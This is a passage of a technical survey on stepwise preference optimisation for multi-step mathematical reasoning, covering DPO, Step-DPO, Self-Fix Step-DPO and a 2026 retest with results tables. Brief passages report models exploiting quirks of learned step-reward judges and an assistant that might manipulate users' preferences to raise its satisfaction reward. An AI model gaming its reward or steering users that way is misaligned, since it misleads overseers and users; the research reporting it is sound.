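# Stepwise preference optimisation for multi-step reasoning

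## Why compare steps instead of whole answers

Stepwise preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on problems that take several steps of reasoning, such as competition mathematics and formal proofs. The model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The steps in a chain of thought may be numbered lines, paragraphs or, in a formal proof, single tactics (commands to a program that checks the proof). A stepwise method starts from a prefix, which is the problem plus all the steps written so far, and trains the model on two candidate next steps, one marked chosen and one marked rejected. Training makes the chosen step more likely and the rejected step less likely.

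Stepwise methods adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 technique that compares two complete answers. Comparing steps takes more work, since a person or a program has to find where a solution went wrong. The reasons for doing it anyway come from an older debate about whether to train a model on its answers or on its reasoning.

### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision trains a model with a signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. For a problem $x$ and an answer $y$, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this reward as 1 if a checking program accepts $y$ and 0 otherwise. Process supervision gives a signal for each step. If $z_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ steps of a solution with $T$ steps, the total reward is

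$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t}),$$

where $r_t$ scores step $t$ in the light of the steps before it. Outcome rewards cost little wherever a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding, but a score of 0 leaves open which of twenty lines was at fault. Process rewards fill that gap. They are harder to collect, and a model can learn to exploit them if the scoring is badly specified.

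One motive for process supervision is credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a long solution led to its success or failure. In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out that most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more of them failed adds little information. It is more useful to learn that the first error is at step seven, because this also establishes that the first six steps were sound.

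The other motive is to get reasoning that people can check. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) note that annotators can only approve steps they understand, so process supervision selects for understandable steps. Outcome supervision rewards a right answer however the model reached it. This suits teaching poorly, because a garbled explanation may confuse a student more than it helps. The DeepMind team also raises a longer-term safety concern, that an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Rating each action on its own merits gives no reward for that. They caution, however, that the written steps need not match the computation inside the network, so annotators who approve the text may not be approving the model's actual reasoning.

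### How DPO learns from a pair

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Before 2023, developers usually used such pairs in two stages. They first trained a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

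Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. They began from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $r$ is a hidden reward and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. They then used a known result about the reinforcement learning stage: if $\pi$ is the language model that best trades reward against drift, the reward must equal

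$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward quantity $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities a language model assigns to texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

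In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the pairs in the training set. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. Without the reference model, an answer that was improbable from the start would look like one that training had made less likely.

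The parameter $\beta$ sets how far the model has to move from its reference to reduce the loss by a given amount. At the start both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss for each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$, but to 0.41 with $\beta = 0.5$. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to its reference.

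Rafailov and colleagues also derived the gradient, the direction in which each pair moves the model's parameters. It raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ with the same weight. That weight is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks as the ranking improves.

### What a whole-answer pair does to correct steps

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses this problem as an illustration: find the least positive integer $x$ for which $x + 4609$ leaves a remainder of 2104 when divided by 12. (The wording is sloppy, since a remainder on division by 12 must be less than 12, but the intended condition is clearly $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$.) The paper's model produced a wrong solution, which condensed to five steps is as follows.

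1. We know that $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$.
2. So $x \equiv 2104 - 4609 \pmod{12}$.
3. The difference $2104 - 4609$ is $-2505$.
4. Adding 12 until the number is positive gives $-2505 + 12 \cdot 210 = 30$.
5. Since $30 \equiv 6 \pmod{12}$, the answer is 6.

The fourth step is wrong because the sum is 15. The right answer is 3. A correct solution can take another route, since 4609 leaves remainder 1 and 2104 leaves remainder 4, so $x + 1 \equiv 4$ and $x = 3$. When the two solutions are paired, the correct one is labelled as chosen and the first as rejected.

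A language model writes text piece by piece, so the log-probability of the rejected answer is a sum over its steps $s_1, \dots, s_5$, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \log \pi_\theta(s_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}).$$

DPO lowers this sum, in which every term carries the same weight. It therefore pushes down steps 1, 2 and 3, which are correct, exactly as hard as step 4. It also pushes down step 5, which is a valid deduction from a wrong number. The chosen solution contains none of these steps, so it doesn't directly offset this effect. This is Lai and colleagues' main objection to whole-answer DPO in mathematics, where the first error tends to come midway through a solution.

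Training on many pairs can reduce the damage done by a single pair. If the model samples many solutions to the same problem, some will start with the same three correct steps and reach the right answer. When those solutions are the preferred ones in a pair, training makes the three steps more likely. Over enough pairs, training should favour the correct steps over the faulty fourth one. But this may take many pairs, particularly for long solutions that the model rarely finishes correctly.

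A pair with a shared prefix avoids the problem without any averaging. Keep steps 1 to 3, written $s_{1:3}$, and let the two candidates differ only in the fourth. The rejected step $s_l$ is the one above. The chosen step $s_w$ divides $-2505$ by 12, finds a remainder of $-9$ and adds 12 to get 3. For the chosen text, the log-ratio in the DPO loss splits in two:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_{1:3}, s_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{1:3}, s_w \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_{1:3} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{1:3} \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{1:3})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{1:3})}.$$

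The rejected text splits in the same way, with $s_l$ in place of $s_w$ and an identical first term. The loss subtracts one log-ratio from the other, so the first terms cancel and leave

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{1:3})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{1:3})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{1:3})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{1:3})}\right).$$

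Lai and colleagues train on the average of this loss over many pairs. It is ordinary DPO with the prefix in place of the prompt, so only the data changes. The correct early steps add no terms to the gradient.

Only the steps before the fork cancel. If both candidates continue to a final answer, the later steps stay in the loss because they are conditional on different fourth steps. Cutting both candidates off after the fourth step removes these later steps. All steps also share the same network parameters, so an update aimed at step 4 can still shift the probability of step 1, even though step 1 has cancelled out of the loss.

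### Early evidence for process supervision

The first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision, by Uesato and colleagues, found similar error rates on final answers. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate the full human-written solutions in the dataset. For outcome supervision, they started from a model prompted with five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions per problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. With a majority vote over 96 samples at test time, the process-trained model got 22.3% of final answers wrong and the outcome-trained model got 23.5% wrong. Adding a reward model, trained only on final answers, to pick among the samples lowered the error rates to 14.8% and 16.6%.

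The models' reasoning did differ, however. Human annotators looked at solutions whose final answer was right and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. Without a reward model, 11.4% of the process-trained model's correct answers rested on a faulty step, against 19.8% for the outcome-trained model. With the reward model, the figures were 4.4% and 12.4%. One of the outcome-trained model's solutions, about how many face masks somebody uses in two days, includes the line "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the correct answer of 12. The annotators often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to object, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

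The reward model trained only on final answers, however, matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer. When they trained a model against this reward model instead of against the final answers, the rate of faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Final-answer labels therefore seemed to provide much of the benefit of step labels, at least on easy arithmetic, though Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be peculiar to mathematics.

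*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later addressed that warning theoretically. It studies models that write out a thought before predicting whether a solution is correct, and that are rewarded only for the prediction. If the predictions are accurate and success depends closely on which steps are right, the thought must carry information about the steps. This guarantee weakens when success depends only loosely on individual steps.

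Lightman and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on harder material, using versions of GPT-4 and MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. People labelled the steps of sampled solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They used it to train a process reward model, which scores each step, and multiplied the step scores to score the whole solution. They then tested ways of picking one solution out of 1,860 for each of 500 problems kept out of training. The process reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

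The two reward models had learned from quite different training sets, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of supervision. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it at small scale, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers and the same solutions for every method. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. They explain the earlier tie by the amount of supervision used. In their curves, a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage of process supervision appears once both are scaled up.

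This is good evidence that step labels make a better judge. It is weaker evidence for training a solver on steps, since the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the judge's feedback. The figures on the dataset itself may be more relevant to step pairs. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions ended correctly. The team deliberately picked convincing wrong solutions, so ordinary samples would show a different ratio, but these figures give some idea of how many correct steps a rejected answer can contain. For about the first 5% of the labels, people rated several alternative next steps for the same partial solution, which is the same layout as step pairs. The team stopped doing this because the alternatives were often repetitive, which made the process cumbersome.

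Later work has found weaknesses in learned step scores. A process reward model learns from imperfect labels, and *VeriGate* (2026) cites several cases in which models trained directly against one learned to exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a model that took its step rewards from GPT-4o-mini drifted into a chatty, thinking-out-loud style, probably because the judge mistook self-questioning prose for careful reasoning. Step pairs fixed in advance give a model less opportunity to exploit such quirks during training, but pairs chosen by a flawed judge still reflect that judge's preferences.

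### The case for whole-answer pairs

A mathematical result from 2025 undercuts the idea that outcome labels are inherently too coarse. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, imagine a dataset of solutions with only a total score for each. One can fit a reward for every step by asking that the step rewards add up to the observed totals, and then train on those as if somebody had supplied them. They prove that the resulting error in estimating how well a model performs is at most of the order of

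$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage: it is large if the data seldom contain the steps that the model in question would take. The result is a rigorous version of the averaging argument above, and they extend it to DPO. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from a shortage of information in outcome labels. The bound is not an especially cheap one, however. To hold the error constant under it, doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many solutions.

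The strongest practical counter-evidence is older. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, a study from Meta and New York University, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on pairs of complete chains of thought, with no information about individual steps. For each GSM8K problem they sampled 30 solutions, sorted them by final answer and formed ten pairs of a right and a wrong one. They added one term to the loss:

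$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The new term is the ordinary loss for imitating the chosen answer, including its reasoning, divided by the answer's length $|y_w|$, with $\alpha$ set to 1. After each round, the newly trained model produced new pairs for the next round and served as its reference model. The experiments on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, used the same procedure.

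| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Imitation of the chosen answers only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the added term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the added term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Plain DPO and the first round used the same pairs, so comparing them isolates the effect of the added term. The term raised accuracy by eleven points on GSM8K and by five on MATH, where plain DPO did not improve the model. Later rounds also benefit from fresh sampling. On GSM8K, two rounds reached 78.0%, while one round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%. The ARC result is striking because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some chosen chains must have reached the correct letter through nonsensical reasoning.

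The extra term matters because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which can widen while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Pang and colleagues saw this on GSM8K, where the probability of the chosen chains fell during training with plain DPO. With the added term, the chosen chains became more likely and the rejected chains less likely. Imitation alone made both more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the fault as learning to tell good reasoning from bad without learning to produce it, and lists the combined loss as a setting in TRL, a training library.

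*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen text's probability during training. This does harm if the lost probability goes to bad answers, but not if it goes to equally good ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same decline on test data and names similarity between the chosen and rejected texts as an important cause. This is a concern for step pairs, since two attempts at the same step are likely to be similar. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an earlier fix, the Smaug method, which adds a safeguard for the chosen text because DPO can lose accuracy on pairs that differ by only a few edits. Sharing a prefix protects the correct early steps, but it does not stop the chosen step from losing probability.

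The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) suggests that whole-answer DPO may fall short on multi-step reasoning because it overlooks credit for individual steps. That is probably only part of the explanation, since some of the shortfall lay in the loss. Pang and colleagues did not test step pairs. Two months later, Lai and colleagues reported that step pairs outperformed whole-answer DPO on MATH, but their baseline was plain DPO, without the term Pang and colleagues had added to the loss. Whole-answer pairs remain in use. *LegalDrill* (2026), for example, builds on repeated rounds of DPO for legal reasoning.

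## Step-DPO and its 2026 retest

Lai and colleagues published Step-DPO, the simplest of the stepwise methods, in June 2024. It compares a single chosen step with a single rejected step after the same prefix of correct steps. The loss for each pair is the one derived above for the congruence problem, $-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the log-ratio of the chosen step minus that of the rejected step. Two related methods, Self-Explore and Step-Controlled DPO, keep a whole continuation as the chosen text and need no judge.

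Like any DPO loss, the Step-DPO loss starts at 0.693. Suppose that after some updates the chosen step's log-ratio has risen to 0.5 and the rejected step's has fallen to $-1.5$. The chosen step is now 1.65 times as likely as it was, and the rejected step 0.22 times as likely. The gap $\Delta$ between the log-ratios is 2, so with $\beta = 0.4$ the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8) = 0.371$. The pair's weight in the gradient, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, has dropped from 0.2 to 0.124. Step-DPO lacks the extra term that Pang and colleagues added, so nothing in its loss keeps the chosen step from losing probability.

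### From a wrong answer to a step pair

Making a pair takes three stages, the first of which is error collection. Lai and colleagues give the model problems with known answers and start its response with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:" so that it numbers its steps. They keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer.

Next, GPT-4 or a person reads each wrong solution from the top and stops at the first wrong step. In the code that Lai and colleagues released, the judge is GPT-4o, and its prompt contains a correct solution alongside the wrong one. This makes marking much easier, but it means the pipeline needs worked solutions, not just final answers. GPT-4o writes an analysis of at most 200 words and then labels each step correct, neutral or incorrect. The script cuts the solution at the first step labelled neutral or incorrect, so the judge may have labelled some rejected steps only neutral.

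The third stage, rectification, returns to the last correct step and has the model try again. The released script samples 20 continuations from each prefix and keeps those that reach the right answer. Each distinct first step among them becomes a chosen step, paired with the same rejected step. If all 20 fail, the problem drops out of the dataset. The pairs therefore cover only mistakes that the model can sometimes avoid without help.

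A continuation can also reach the right answer through a faulty step, which would then enter the dataset as a good example. Lai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 or a person also check the chosen steps, but the released scripts do not include this check.

The congruence problem illustrates each stage of the pipeline. The model's solution ends in 6 and the known answer is 3, so error collection keeps it. The judge approves steps 1 to 3 and rejects step 4. The pipeline deletes everything after the label "Step 4:" and lets the model continue from there. One continuation ends in 3, so its fourth step becomes the chosen text. The pipeline discards the later steps of both solutions.

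In this pair, the chosen step is several sentences long and nearly finishes the problem, while the rejected step is one line. A step here is whatever the model writes between two labels, so the chosen and rejected steps can contain quite different amounts of reasoning.

### Whose corrections work best

Lai and colleagues found that self-generated corrections improved Qwen2-7B more than corrections written by GPT-4, which was already reading the solutions. Qwen2-7B is a model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, it scored 54.8% on MATH. Training on pairs with GPT-4's corrections raised the score to 55.1%, while pairs with self-generated corrections raised it to 55.8%.

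Their explanation is that text written by GPT-4 or a person is improbable under the model being trained, which makes its probability hard to raise. The reference model cancels the low starting probability out of the loss, so the explanation concerns how training proceeds, not what the loss rewards. The difference of 0.7 points, or 35 of the 5,000 test problems, is suggestive but small.

The released training scripts are hard to reconcile with this finding. They train a 7-billion-parameter model and two 72-billion-parameter models on the same 10,795 pairs, and the sampling scripts use Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The pairs can hardly be self-generated for all three models. Yet the largest gains in the paper were for models of 70 billion parameters or more. Either corrections from a related model are close enough to self-generated ones, or the source of the correction matters less than the ablation suggests.

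### The 2024 experiments

Lai and colleagues collected 374,000 solutions written by DeepSeekMath, a mathematical language model, filtered them by final answer, and used 299,000 for supervised fine-tuning of their starting models. The rest, together with some algebra word problems from the AQuA dataset, supplied the problems for the step pairs. Models of 7 billion parameters made eight passes over the pairs, and models above 30 billion made four. With 128 pairs per update, that is roughly 670 updates for the small models and 340 for the large ones. The paper gives $\beta$ as 0.5 for the 72-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the others, but the released scripts use 0.5 for the small model and 0.4 for the large ones.

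The central experiment compares Step-DPO with plain DPO on whole answers, using 5,000 pairs for each.

| MATH accuracy (%) | Start | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

Step-DPO gained more than DPO at both sizes, by 0.8 points (40 problems) for the small model and 1.6 points (80 problems) for the large one. With 5,000 problems, the sampling error on a single score near 55% is about 0.7 points, so the small model's advantage alone is weak evidence. The large model's is more convincing. Lai and colleagues also checked how often each trained model ranked the chosen text above the rejected one on held-out pairs. The DPO models did so less often, and their margin between the two texts soon stopped growing.

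Training on the full dataset, which added a second 5,000 pairs, raised the large model slightly, to 64.7%, and left the small one at 55.8%. Across the fine-tuned models, MATH gains grew with size, from 1.0 point for Qwen2-7B to 2.0 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 2.6 for Llama-3-70B and 3.0 for Qwen2-72B. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have ability that imitation has not yet brought out. GSM8K scores changed less, by 0 to 1.1 points for the same models.

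Step-DPO also helped models that had already been through reinforcement learning. On MATH, DeepSeekMath-RL went from 51.7% to 53.2%, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct from 69.4% to 70.8%. The published starting score for Qwen2-72B-Instruct was 59.7%, but Lai and colleagues got 69.4% by using their own prompt. The prompt therefore raised the score by nearly seven times as much as Step-DPO did, so small differences in how two groups run the test could easily hide a gain from Step-DPO or be mistaken for one.

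Step-DPO also tested its models on harder competition problems without changing the training data. On Odyssey-MATH, the fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter model improved from 44.2% to 47.0% and the instruct model from 47.0% to 50.1%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the fine-tuned model went from one correct answer to three, while the instruct model fell from five to four. Neither change means much with so few problems.

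In one of the paper's examples, Step-DPO corrects a single error in an otherwise sound solution. The task is to count the integers $t$ whose square root is between 2 and 3.5. Qwen2-72B-Instruct correctly derives $4 < t < 12.25$, then excludes 12, wrongly judging that it is not strictly less than 12.25, and answers 7. After Step-DPO, the model includes 12 and answers 8.

### The 2026 retest

In August 2026, a team mainly from Singapore reran Step-DPO on seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*. MATH, GSM8K and AIME are far too easy for the strongest models of late 2026, and even the small Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 83.6% on MATH and 95.2% on GSM8K before the retest.

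The team added two tests from outside the training material: 385 problems from Chinese university entrance examinations (GaoKao 2023) and 272 undergraduate science and engineering problems (OCW). The table gives each model's starting score on MATH and then the change in percentage points after Step-DPO.

| Model | MATH at start (%) | MATH | GSM8K | GaoKao 2023 | OCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT | 51.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +5.2 | −1.1 |
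| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | +1.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 55.7 | +1.4 | +1.2 | +3.2 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +9.6 | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.4 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +3.4 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 78.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.5 |

All seven models improved on MATH, by an average of 0.9 points, which is about what Lai and colleagues had found for small fine-tuned models. GSM8K scores hardly changed. The changes on the two outside tests are larger but erratic, partly because those tests are small. The 1.1-point loss on OCW, for example, amounts to three problems. Unusually, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 37 more GaoKao problems but gained only one point on MATH. A change in how the model presents its answers might explain such a jump, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures.

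Three of the retested models also appear in the original work. On MATH, Qwen2-7B-SFT gained 1.4 points in the retest, compared with 1.0 originally, and DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT gained 0.1, compared with 1.2. The results differed most for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Lai and colleagues reported that it rose from 53.0% to 58.6%, a gain of 5.6 points, but in the retest it rose from 55.7% to 57.1%, a gain of 1.4. The higher starting score accounts for 2.7 points of the 4.2-point difference, and the lower final score accounts for the other 1.5. Much of the original gain may therefore reflect a low baseline measurement.

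However, the retest used a different training set-up. Its models trained for three epochs over the pairs, while the original small models trained for eight. The learning rate was the same, but the batch size was 4 instead of 128. If 4 is the total per update, the retest's models received about 8,000 small updates instead of about 670 large ones, so fewer epochs did not necessarily mean less training. It is hard to tell which set-up should favour Step-DPO. The retest team's formula for the loss also omits the reference model, although they describe their implementation as following Lai and colleagues.

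The retest has two other limitations. The team trained every model on the 2024 dataset instead of resampling corrections from each one, so Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 learned from steps that other models had written. If self-generated corrections matter as much as the original ablation suggests, the full pipeline might do better than these results. The largest model tested also had 14 billion parameters, while the original gains were largest above 70 billion.

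The main comparison also contains no model trained with DPO on whole answers, so the retest does not check whether step pairs work better than whole-answer pairs. It does support the claim that Step-DPO gives small models a modest improvement on MATH. Neither study compares Step-DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that learns from groups of complete answers, but the work on Iterative Step-DPO does.

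### Learning to repair a wrong step

Every prefix in the Step-DPO dataset is correct up to the fork. The model learns to avoid the wrong step, but it never practises what to do once it has written one. The Singapore team's own method, Self-Fix Step-DPO, adds a second stage of training for this situation. The prefix now consists of the correct steps $s_{1:k-1}$ followed by the wrong step $s_k^-$, and the loss is

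$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fix}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c_k^+ \mid x, s_{1:k-1}, s_k^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_k^+ \mid x, s_{1:k-1}, s_k^-)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_{k+1}^- \mid x, s_{1:k-1}, s_k^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{k+1}^- \mid x, s_{1:k-1}, s_k^-)}\right)\right].$$

The rejected text $s_{k+1}^-$ is the step that followed the error in the original solution. The chosen text $c_k^+$ is a repair, made of a phrase that flags the mistake plus a correct version of step $k$.

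In the congruence problem, the new prefix would contain steps 1 to 3 and the false sum that gives 30. The rejected text would be the next line, $x \equiv 30 \pmod{12}$. The chosen text might begin "The previous step is incorrect" and then divide $-2505$ by 12. The rejected line follows validly from the false sum, so the pair penalises continuing from the error without correcting it.

These pairs take almost no work to build once the Step-DPO dataset exists. The team built 8,416 of them by rearranging the original pairs and adding a stock phrase such as "Wait, this doesn't seem right" before the correct step. In a variant called SFS-DPO-R, GPT-4o also writes an explanation of the error, which goes between the phrase and the correct step. Both versions start from the models already trained for three epochs with Step-DPO, then train for four epochs on the repair pairs.

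The next table averages the changes over all seven models, in percentage points from their starting scores.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | GaoKao 2023 | OCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | +0.9 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| Self-Fix with explanations | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.0 | +4.2 |

Self-Fix Step-DPO beat Step-DPO in 11 of the 14 comparisons on MATH and GSM8K, and the version with explanations did so in 12. But most of the improvement on MATH was already present after the first stage. Repair pairs added 0.2 points on average, or about half a point with explanations. This doesn't fit well with the Self-Fix team's conclusion that the main advantage comes from training on corrections rather than from finer-grained preferences. The OCW results support that conclusion better. Qwen2-7B-SFT scored 15.8% there with Step-DPO and 23.9% with Self-Fix, a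 difference of 22 problems.

The team tested the differences between Self-Fix and Step-DPO on MATH and GSM8K with McNemar's test, which counts only the problems that one model got right and the other got wrong. Six of the 14 differences were significant for Self-Fix, and nine for the version with explanations. At least one of the significant results is surprising, because Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 86.2% on GSM8K with Step-DPO and 86.6% with Self-Fix, a difference of five problems out of 1,319. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a difference of five can be significant only if no answer changed from right to wrong, which would be rare after four more epochs of training.

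How often the models actually correct their mistakes is also uncertain. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* defines the self-correction rate as the share of correct solutions among those in which the model tries to correct itself. In the discussion, however, the researchers treat it as how often models correct themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate is 28.8% after Self-Fix, compared with 45.3% and 46.5% for the rival methods LEMMA and S²R. The researchers interpret the lower rate as a sign of healthy restraint, but under their own definition it would mean that Self-Fix's corrections succeed less often.

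On a separate measure, Self-Fix flagged 33.2% of wrong steps, while its rivals flagged about half of them. Yet its final accuracy on MATH was higher, at 51.0% against 48.5% and 48.7%. Step-DPO without any repair training scored 51.8% with the same Llama model. Self-Fix's advantage over its rivals therefore cannot be attributed to better self-correction.

The sample solutions show both useful and dubious repairs. In one problem, a custodian has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each, and the model must calculate what share of the working day this takes. Qwen2-7B-SFT divides the 20 hours of cleaning by a single eight-hour day and gets 250%. It flags this result as impossible but repeats the same calculation many times. After training with explained repairs, the model makes the same error and twice identifies the wrong step as the cause, but then corrects the working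 time to 40 hours and reaches the correct answer of 50%.

Another problem asks for the largest possible value of $a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2$ when four nonnegative numbers add up to 1. The trained model misapplies an inequality to get an upper bound of 1, then wrongly concludes that the maximum is $1/4$. It then labels the previous step incorrect and gives the correct answer, 1. In a problem about an octagon, the trained model calculates an area of $3/4$, then gives the correct answer, $1/2$, in the next line without explaining the change. Both solutions count as successes when only the final answer is scored. Uesato and colleagues had human annotators look for this kind of solution, in which faulty reasoning ends in a correct answer.

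### More training or better pairs

The Step-DPO models in the retest stop after the first stage, while the Self-Fix models go on to a second. The first stage uses about 32,000 pairs, counting repeats, and the second adds nearly 34,000. A Self-Fix model therefore trains on roughly twice as many examples as the Step-DPO model it is compared with. The added pairs also reuse the correct steps from the first stage, so the model sees those steps four more times, although in a new position.

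The original results suggest that training length matters. With eight epochs and no repair stage, Lai and colleagues reported 58.6% on MATH and 87.9% on GSM8K for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, compared with 58.6% and 86.6% for Self-Fix. For Qwen2-7B-SFT, the original Step-DPO scores were 55.8% and 88.5%, and the Self-Fix scores were 55.6% and 87.9%. For DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT, Step-DPO scored higher on MATH and Self-Fix scored higher on GSM8K. These comparisons are rough because the two groups measured different starting scores, but they give little reason to think that repair pairs improve results on these two tests beyond what longer Step-DPO training could achieve.

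In one ablation, the team trained both Qwen2-7B models on the repair pairs alone, without the Step-DPO stage. Both scored 53.1% on MATH, below their starting scores of 53.9% and 55.7%. (For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the team reports a shortfall of 4.1 points against full Self-Fix, but the scores imply 5.5. Either shortfall would leave the model below its starting score.) The ablation suggests that not just any extra training would have helped, and that repair pairs help only after a model has trained on ordinary step pairs.

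The order of training also seems to matter. When the team mixed the two kinds of pairs in a single stage, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 56.9% on MATH, just under its 57.1% with Step-DPO alone. Qwen2-7B-SFT scored 53.3%, two points below its Step-DPO score. According to the team, a model that reasons poorly from step to step gets noisy signals when it has to learn detection and repair at the same time.

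None of these experiments keeps the amount of training fixed while changing only the kind of pair in the second stage. A control could do this by training the Step-DPO models for four more epochs on ordinary step pairs, with the same batch size and learning rate as the repair stage. Without this control, the extra training remains a plausible explanation for the small gains over Step-DPO on MATH and GSM8K. The larger gain on OCW is harder to explain this way, but that test has only 272 problems, and the team reported no significance tests for it.

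## Self-Explore and Step-Controlled DPO, which need no judge

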